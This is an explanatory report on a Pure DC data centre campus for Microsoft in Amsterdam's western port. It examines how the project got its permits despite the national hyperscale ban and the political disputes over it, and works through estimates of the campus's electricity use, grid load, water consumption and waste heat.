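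The province of Noord-Holland has its own strategy, which allows data centres only in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon, the municipality that includes Middenmeer. The province accepts no new hyperscale projects while the strategy is in force.

### How the project got its permits

Whether the national ban applied depended on the date of the permit application. Keijzer told parliament that authorities had to judge applications made on or before 16 February 2022 under the old rules. DutchNews says the project can go ahead despite both bans because the plans go back to 2016, but announcing a project does not protect it from later rules.

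The building permit application dates from 3 December 2019, according to the minister's written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). That was in the middle of Amsterdam's one-year freeze. The regional environmental agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, granted the permit on the city's behalf on 6 November 2020, four months after the freeze ended and exactly six years before the occupation. The minister did not explain how officials handled the application during the freeze.

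The official notice in the Staatscourant (2020) names Caransa Groep B.V. as the applicant and openly describes the three towers as one data centre, "DC Westpoort".

The 2020 permit also allowed the towers to exceed the zoning plan's height limit. Without the extra height, the developer would have struggled to fit so much capacity onto the plot. Dutch authorities usually have some discretion over such exceptions, so the city could probably have refused this one. Officials who now present the permit as a simple consequence of the rules at the time leave out that choice.

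*Beoordeling milieueffectrapportageplicht* (2022), an April 2022 notice from the environment agency Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, lists three separate data centres, with one tower each for FalconConnect 1, FalconConnect 2 and FalconConnect 3. On 11 April these companies had applied for the environmental permits that a data centre needs before it can operate, which cover matters such as noise. The agency assessed the three towers in a single procedure and decided that they did not need an environmental impact report.

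The companies applied for the environmental permits almost eight weeks after the national ban began, which is awkward for the project's defenders. According to the explanatory note to the permanent rule, authorities cannot grant a hyperscale a permit if the application came after the ban began. The argument that "the permit came first" is therefore strong for the building permit but incomplete for the environmental ones. Boekholt-O'Sullivan did not address this when members of parliament asked whether officials could have taken the coming ban into account. She discussed the 2020 permit and then cited the area of the campus, which is the better argument because it applies to every permit, whatever its date.

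Pieter Grinwis asked in parliament why the project had been divided into three if it was already legal. Keijzer gave no reason. Separate companies can make it easier to finance, let or sell each tower, and Grinwis said the applicants had claimed the building was for many providers. The owners may also have wanted some protection against stricter rules.

The timing does not establish their motive. A document list released by the province includes a shareholder register for FalconConnect 1 dated 28 December 2021, which suggests that the new company structure was being set up before the ban. But earlier that month, the incoming government had announced in its coalition agreement that it would tighten the rules for hyperscales.

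Official documents did not describe the project consistently. On 15 July 2025 the agency, acting for the province, granted three environmental permits, one for each tower. On the same day it approved changes to the façades and two water tanks under the 2020 building permit. Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Besluit omgevingsvergunning, Plimsollweg 3, 13 en 23, Amsterdam, wijziging verleende omgevingsvergunning* (2025) describes all three addresses as a single data centre.

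The province took more than three years to decide on the environmental permits, at least partly because of an integrity check under the Bibob Act, which lets Dutch public bodies investigate whether someone might use a permit to commit crimes or launder money. The document list in Provincie Noord-Holland's *beslissing op uw Woo-verzoek* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that officials suspended their decision while a national office gave advice.

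One email on the list has a subject line about a "negative" Bibob advice on an application by Westpoort Datacenter B.V., which was then due to build the project. The advice is secret, and the province later granted the permits. The subject line does not prove wrongdoing, and it dates from before Pure DC announced its purchase. But the public cannot check how the province resolved the matter.

### Who objected

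The province's executive approved draft permits on 18 March 2025, according to the same release by Provincie Noord-Holland, and the agency then invited comments. It received none on the draft permit for the second tower, according to Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Vergunning verleend* (2025). People with a direct interest could appeal to a court until 17 September.

Boekholt-O'Sullivan told parliament in April 2026 that an appeal against the environmental permitting was still pending, but did not say who had brought it or why. Separately, the law firm Labré Advocaten had asked for the province's files on behalf of an unnamed client the day after the permits were granted. A later objection, heard in March 2026, was about the documents the province withheld, not the permits themselves.

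The campaign groups wrote to the province through their lawyers in a letter dated 10 December 2025, almost three months after the deadline for appeals. They called the project a speculative development and argued that a well-functioning democracy should be able to reconsider earlier decisions. They also wanted to know who owned it, according to W.Media.

There is no public evidence that the city knew in 2020 that a single company would rent everything. Boekholt-O'Sullivan said that data centre customers do not have to tell the Dutch authorities what they will use the servers for.

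Knowing the tenant would not have changed the legal outcome. The campus would have been too small to count as a hyperscale even if Microsoft had signed the original application. The explanatory note describes hyperscales as often having one large customer, but the definition does not require one.

### The case for calling it evasion

Grinwis compared the project to tax avoidance, which may follow the letter of the law but not its spirit. He has a point about the spirit, since Boekholt-O'Sullivan wrote that the national rule was introduced because of the effect on both space and energy. The campus takes up little land but draws as much power from the grid as a hyperscale data centre.

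It is harder to blame the applicants for that. They proposed the three towers more than two years before the ban, so they cannot have chosen the height to exploit a definition that did not yet exist. The government then wrote a definition that left out tall data centres, and said so in print. The project did not need this loophole for its building permit.

Boekholt-O'Sullivan confirmed that the same three towers would still fall outside the national ban if a developer applied for them today. Amsterdam's moratorium and the queue for electricity would be the obstacles. A city with neither would have to write its own rules to block a similar project.

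Pure DC has said little about the accusation beyond announcing that it has its permits. Steven van Weyenberg, then an alderman for the liberal party D66, defended the city's decision in the summer of 2025, calling it "good governance" to let this and five other planned data centres go ahead, according to Techzine. Fahid Minhas, director of the property developers' association Neprom, told NVM that it was galling to put a hyperscaler in the western port, where the city has planned a district called Haven-Stad with 40,000 to 70,000 homes.

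### What politicians have done since

Grinwis proposed changing "and" to "or" in the definition, so that either 10 hectares or 70 MW would be enough. Keijzer said that could be an option but left the decision to the next government. The Tweede Kamer's record shows that she also wondered whether the project was wise for a region with such a crowded grid. When asked how many other data centres could still use old permits, she said she had no overview.

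Parliament later adopted a motion by Grinwis and others. In response, Boekholt-O'Sullivan promised to investigate whether the government needs extra policy for future cases. She did not commit to Grinwis's new definition and saw no further lessons in the affair. She also declined to meet the campaign groups because the city and province were already going to talk to them.

Changing the word would close the gap for future projects but would not by itself stop this one, because the existing rule exempts data centres that already have a building permit, and a new version would probably do the same.

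### Whether the permits can still be withdrawn

Kostić, a member of parliament for the Partij voor de Dieren, asked Keijzer to have outside lawyers look for a way to stop the project. Keijzer called that a waste of time and money. She said that people must be able to rely on a permit even when political opinion changes, and that a government that revokes one has to pay damages.

Boekholt-O'Sullivan went further in April, writing that as far as she knew, the permit could be changed or revoked only if new legislation, for example on the environment, applied to it. But in the same answers she wrote that the city and provincial councils could discuss reconsidering such decisions, along with legal certainty and compensation. This leaves some doubt about whether withdrawal is impossible or only very expensive. Dutch law also allows authorities to withdraw a permit that has long gone unused, but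 that is of little help now that construction is under way.

The pending appeal is a more realistic threat to the project than a political decision to withdraw the permits. If a judge annulled the environmental permits, the towers could not legally operate as data centres, even with a valid building permit. But judges often let an authority repair a faulty decision, so a successful appeal could instead delay the project or lead to stricter conditions. Pure DC can keep building in the meantime, because an appeal does not suspend a permit unless a judge orders it.

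## How much electricity and water the campus would use

The three towers fell outside the national ban because they cover too little ground, but most of the opposition to them concerns electricity. Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water* reports that the permit application puts the campus's electricity use at 807 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. If the application is right, the campus will use about 93 per cent as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households used in 2024 (869.4 GWh).

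### Working out the electricity use

Computers that draw 78 MW continuously use about 683 GWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. Cooling and other overheads add a fifth at the PUE of 1.2 that Pure DC is aiming for, which brings the total to about 820 GWh. The application gives a similar figure of 807 GWh, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.18.

That makes 807 GWh close to the most the campus could use. To reach it, Microsoft would have to fill every hall with servers and run them at full power day and night. In practice, tenants often take years to fill their halls, servers are idle some of the time, and operators keep capacity in reserve.

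| Average load of the computers | Computers only | Whole campus, PUE 1.2 | Compared with Amsterdam's households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 683 GWh | 820 GWh | 94% |
| 80% | 547 GWh | 656 GWh | 75% |
| 60% | 410 GWh | 492 GWh | 57% |
| 30% | 205 GWh | 246 GWh | 28% |

The last row uses Max Schulze's estimate of how much Dutch data centre capacity is in use. A single tenant that leased everything in advance will probably use a larger share. Between 60 and 80 per cent seems a reasonable guess once the halls are full, though servers that train AI models can run near their limit for weeks. The lower rows are slightly too low, because fans, pumps and transformers use some power even when the computers do little. At 60 per cent load and a PUE of 1.3, for example, the campus would use 533 GWh.

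The housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, calculated the electricity use differently in her written answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026). She multiplied the full 99 MW connection by the hours in a year and got about 870 GWh, almost exactly what Amsterdam's households use. She estimated that 22 of the newest offshore wind turbines, at 11 MW each, would produce that much in a year. But the connection's capacity is a maximum, and customers normally use somewhat less.

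The public may never learn which row of the table is closest to the campus's actual use. When the doctoral researcher Marloes de Valk tried to use EU reporting rules from 2023 to find out how much energy Dutch data centres consume, Microsoft and Google withheld their figures as commercially confidential, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*. The demonstrator who complained that nobody can find out what a data centre uses was therefore partly right, although this campus's expected use is public.

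Sources also disagree about whether the campus is efficient enough. Pure DC presents a PUE of 1.2 as the Dutch target, but Techzine writes that new data centres should reach 1.16, a difference of about 22 GWh a year at 80 per cent load. Microsoft could save more by changing its server settings. According to *Rapport koeltechnieken november 2023* (2023), by the regional environment agency Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, a "balanced" power mode cuts a data centre's electricity and water use by about 10 per cent. That would save about 66 GWh a year at the same load but hardly change the PUE, because the computers and the cooling would both use less electricity.

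### Haarlem or Amsterdam

Three news reports attribute different comparisons of the campus's electricity use to the same NRC article of 26 January 2026. Techzine wrote that the campus would use as much electricity as all the households in Haarlem, a city just west of Amsterdam. DutchNews wrote "the city of Haarlem", which would include shops, offices and factories. In November, Gore-Langton wrote in DutchNews that the campus would use as much as the whole of Amsterdam.

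NRC almost certainly compared it with Haarlem. Both January reports mention that city, and the Tweede Kamer's record shows that Kostić did too in a debate about the article the next day. The later version may be a mix-up with the figure for Amsterdam's households, which was in the news by then.

The comparison with Haarlem's households greatly understates the campus's electricity use. Haarlem has less than a fifth of Amsterdam's population, so its households probably use around 160 GWh a year. The campus would use five times as much at the level in the permit application. It would match Haarlem's households only if its computers ran at about a fifth of capacity.

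A comparison with "the city of Haarlem" is much more plausible. Households account for only about a fifth of Dutch electricity use. If the same were true of Haarlem, the whole city would use around 800 GWh, almost the same as the campus at full load. Haarlem has little heavy industry, so its real total is probably lower. NRC may have compared the campus with the whole city, and others may then have narrowed the comparison to households.

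Geef Tegengas said the campus would use as much electricity as all the households in Amsterdam. This is about 8 per cent above the permit figure, so the claim is roughly right about what the campus is permitted to use. It is probably too high for a normal year, because at a load of 80 per cent or less it overstates the campus's use by a third or more.

The comparison with the whole of Amsterdam is wrong under any assumption. The city's households alone use more than the permit figure, and the city's total also includes offices, industry, trams and the existing data centres. Applying the national ratio again gives a total of more than 4,000 GWh for the city, and the campus would use less than a fifth of that amount.

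Data centres accounted for 4.6 per cent of Dutch electricity use in 2024, according to DutchNews. The Netherlands uses roughly 110 to 120 terawatt-hours a year. At full load, the single-tenant campus would need about 0.7 per cent of that, or about 15 per cent of what all Dutch data centres used in 2024.

An undated industry fact sheet, *Datacenters in Noord-Holland*, puts data centres' share of all energy use, including petrol and the gas that heats homes, at 0.44 per cent. This does not contradict the higher figure, which is a share of electricity alone. The electricity share is more useful here because data centres compete with other customers for space on the grid.

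### What the campus takes from the grid

Grid congestion depends on how much power customers draw at the busiest moments, while annual use affects the electricity bill and the number of wind turbines needed. Households use the most electricity in the early evening and little at night. A data centre draws a fairly steady amount, so it adds nearly its full load to the evening peak. The sector's purchases of green electricity do not relieve congestion, because a contract with a wind farm does not add grid capacity in Amsterdam.

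The campus gets its electricity through two public networks. TenneT runs the national high-voltage grid. Liander takes power from that grid and distributes it through the region, including at 50 kilovolts, the voltage the campus uses. A shortage in either network can delay a new customer.

Pure DC's private substation has its own transformers, so the company did not have to wait for Liander to build them. But the substation still depends on public cables and stations that also serve other customers.

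Because the connection is firm, the grid operator must keep the contracted power available even on a cold winter evening, and must plan for it while the towers are still under construction. Some large customers instead have a flexible contract, which requires them to use less when the grid is full. A data centre could do this by postponing non-urgent computing or running on batteries for a few hours. The industry promotes data centres in its fact sheet as a way to help balance the energy network, but Pure DC's contract does not oblige it to do so. Liander could still offer to pay for such reductions, which would relieve the grid without cancelling anything.

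Amsterdam's waiting list for power did not get noticeably shorter during the first half of 2026. City officials counted 591 Liander customers on the list around the time of the NRC article, and NVM Business' *Datacenters & AI* reports about 600 companies and institutions in May. Grinwis told parliament that those waiting include port companies that cannot become more sustainable without a larger connection.

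A power shortage has delayed most of Equinix's planned data centre in Amsterdam-Zuidoost. The company has a permit for four 60-metre towers, which would use 779 GWh a year, almost as much as Microsoft's campus. But TenneT cannot yet supply enough electricity, so Equinix will build one tower first and start on the other three in 2036, DutchNews reports. In the neighbouring province of Utrecht, the shortage led to a six-month stop on new connections. Pure DC's early contract may therefore matter as much as its building permit.

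The city has responded by limiting the total. Gemeente Amsterdam's revised data centre policy, *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters 2020 2030 Amsterdam Duurzaam Digitaal eerste herziening* (2026), describes the approach to new applications as "no, unless", partly because data centres and the grid expansions they need take up a lot of land. In a related planning document, the city capped the data centre connections still possible in Amsterdam at about 350 MVA, the amount needed to honour projects already under way. If the campus is one of them, its 100 MVA takes up almost 30 per cent of that. According to Techzine, the six data centres that the city has let through, including this one, would together double the electricity use of Amsterdam's data centres.

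### Whether cancelling the campus would free power for homes

It would probably free some electricity, but less directly than the activists suggest. Boekholt-O'Sullivan accepted that the campus leaves less electricity for others, but she also wrote that Pure DC could not give up its rights for other purposes. The company could not, for example, hand its 99 MW to a housing corporation of its choice.

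Withdrawing the building permit would not automatically end the electricity contract either. The project has already changed hands once, and a site with a live substation would attract other buyers. A factory or battery operator might take over the connection if the rules allowed it. Homes would benefit only if the capacity went back to the network operator, which would have to allocate it in the regulator's order of priority. Housing projects are included in that order, so they would have a good chance of getting some.

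In theory, 99 MW could serve 33,000 to 50,000 new flats with electric heating, roughly assuming that each adds 2 to 3 kilowatts to the evening peak. This is the same order of magnitude as the 30,000 homes that the grid shortage could delay in Amsterdam, so the activists have some basis for linking the two.

But the calculation assumes that power freed in one part of the grid can be used in any other, and the grid is a network of separate cables and transformers. Power that becomes available in the western port may help homes nearby, for example in the planned Haven-Stad district. It could also help the 8,000 homes that Amsterdam wants to build in Zuidoost if the shortage is in a TenneT station that feeds both areas, but it would do little for them if the bottleneck is a local transformer. Only Liander and TenneT have the data on the load in each part of the network that is needed to work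 out how many homes could go ahead. Schools, clinics and port companies would also want a share of the power.

Conversely, if the campus is finished, 30,000 homes can still be built, because Liander and TenneT are expanding the grid, but they will have to wait for that expansion without those 99 MW.

### Water

Techzine reported that the provincial government told councillors the campus would use up to 420 million litres of water a year. A Dutch resident uses roughly 125 litres a day at home, so this is as much as about 9,000 people, or 1 per cent of Amsterdam's population, use in a year. Nathan Timmer's description of the water use as a "ridiculous amount" is therefore much harder to defend than his group's claim about electricity.

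The water will be pre-treated river water from the Rhine, not drinking water. Waternet, the local water company, will supply it through a separate network for industry. Waternet expects no problems and needed only a booster in the pipes. The developer considered groundwater but dropped the idea after talks with the province.

For most of the year, outside air is enough to cool the servers. When the temperature rises above 15 to 20 degrees, the system also evaporates water to cool the air. The campus should need this adiabatic, or wet, cooling for 1,000 to 1,500 hours a year, or 11 to 17 per cent of the time.

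Water use would therefore peak well above the annual average. Spread over those hours, 420 million litres is 280,000 to 420,000 litres an hour. On a hot day with wet cooling running around the clock, the campus would use 6.7 to 10 million litres, the amount 54,000 to 81,000 people use at home in a day.

This also explains why some reports mention several pools a day and others, such as NVM Business, three a week. The weekly figure averages water use over the year, including the months when the campus needs hardly any. The daily figure describes hot weather, when people also use the most drinking water. The separate network prevents direct competition for tap water, but a long drought that lowered the Rhine could still be a problem.

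Pure DC lists the campus's water usage effectiveness as "N/A" on its project page. This is the number of litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Dividing 420 million litres by 683 million kilowatt-hours gives about 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. The real figure will depend on the weather and on how hard Microsoft runs its servers, and nobody can measure it before the campus opens.

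Figures from elsewhere in Noord-Holland give some sense of scale, though they cover different years, cooling systems and types of water:

| Data centre | Million litres a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Amsterdam campus | 420 | Expected maximum |
| Equinix Zuidoost, first stage | 274 | Expected |
| Equinix Zuidoost, complete | 1,100 | Expected |
| Microsoft, Middenmeer, 2021 | 84 | Measured, during construction |
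| All data centres in Noord-Holland, 2021 | 550 | Reported total |

The complete Equinix site would need more than two and a half times as much water as the Amsterdam campus but slightly less electricity. Water use depends heavily on the cooling system, so estimating it from a data centre's size alone is risky.

Microsoft's data centre in Middenmeer shows the risk of relying on forecasts. DCD's *Drought-stricken Holland discovers Microsoft data center slurped 84m liters of drinking water* reports that, before 2021, the site was expected to use 12 to 20 million litres a year, but it used at least four times as much. Microsoft said the 84 million litres were for the construction phase, while the forecast was for normal operation. If so, the forecast may still have been right, but local people had good reason to be surprised. Middenmeer used drinking water, unlike the plan for Amsterdam.

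Cooling uses a small share of the region's drinking water. In 2020, companies including data centres used 650 million litres for cooling in the area supplied by PWN, the water company for most of the province. That was 0.6 per cent of all the drinking water there, according to written answers in the Tweede Kamer (2022).

### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the campus will produce a great deal of heat. Boekholt-O'Sullivan told parliament that the province had made sure the campus could deliver heat to a building planned across the street, from which a heat network could presumably distribute it. She did not mention an agreement with anyone to take the heat.

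The industry's fact sheet lists a three-tower "SilverFalcon" campus in Amsterdam that could heat about 25,000 homes. SilverFalcon is almost certainly an earlier name for the Microsoft campus, since the companies that applied for its environmental permits were called FalconConnect. If each home needs about 7,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, 25,000 homes would use 175 GWh, about a fifth of the heat the campus would give off at full load.

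Getting the heat to people is harder. The fact sheet itself warns that heat networks take a long time to build, cost a lot and often run late. It gives the number of homes heated for only one finished project, at Nikhef, a physics institute in Amsterdam whose data centre heats about 1,300 student homes. The campus would have to supply 19 times as many. Server heat is also usually too cool for radiators in older homes, so the network may need heat pumps, which would add to the electricity used.

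Reusing the heat could replace a good deal of natural gas in winter, but it would do little to reduce the campus's water use, because the towers need wet cooling on warm days, when hardly anyone has the heating on.
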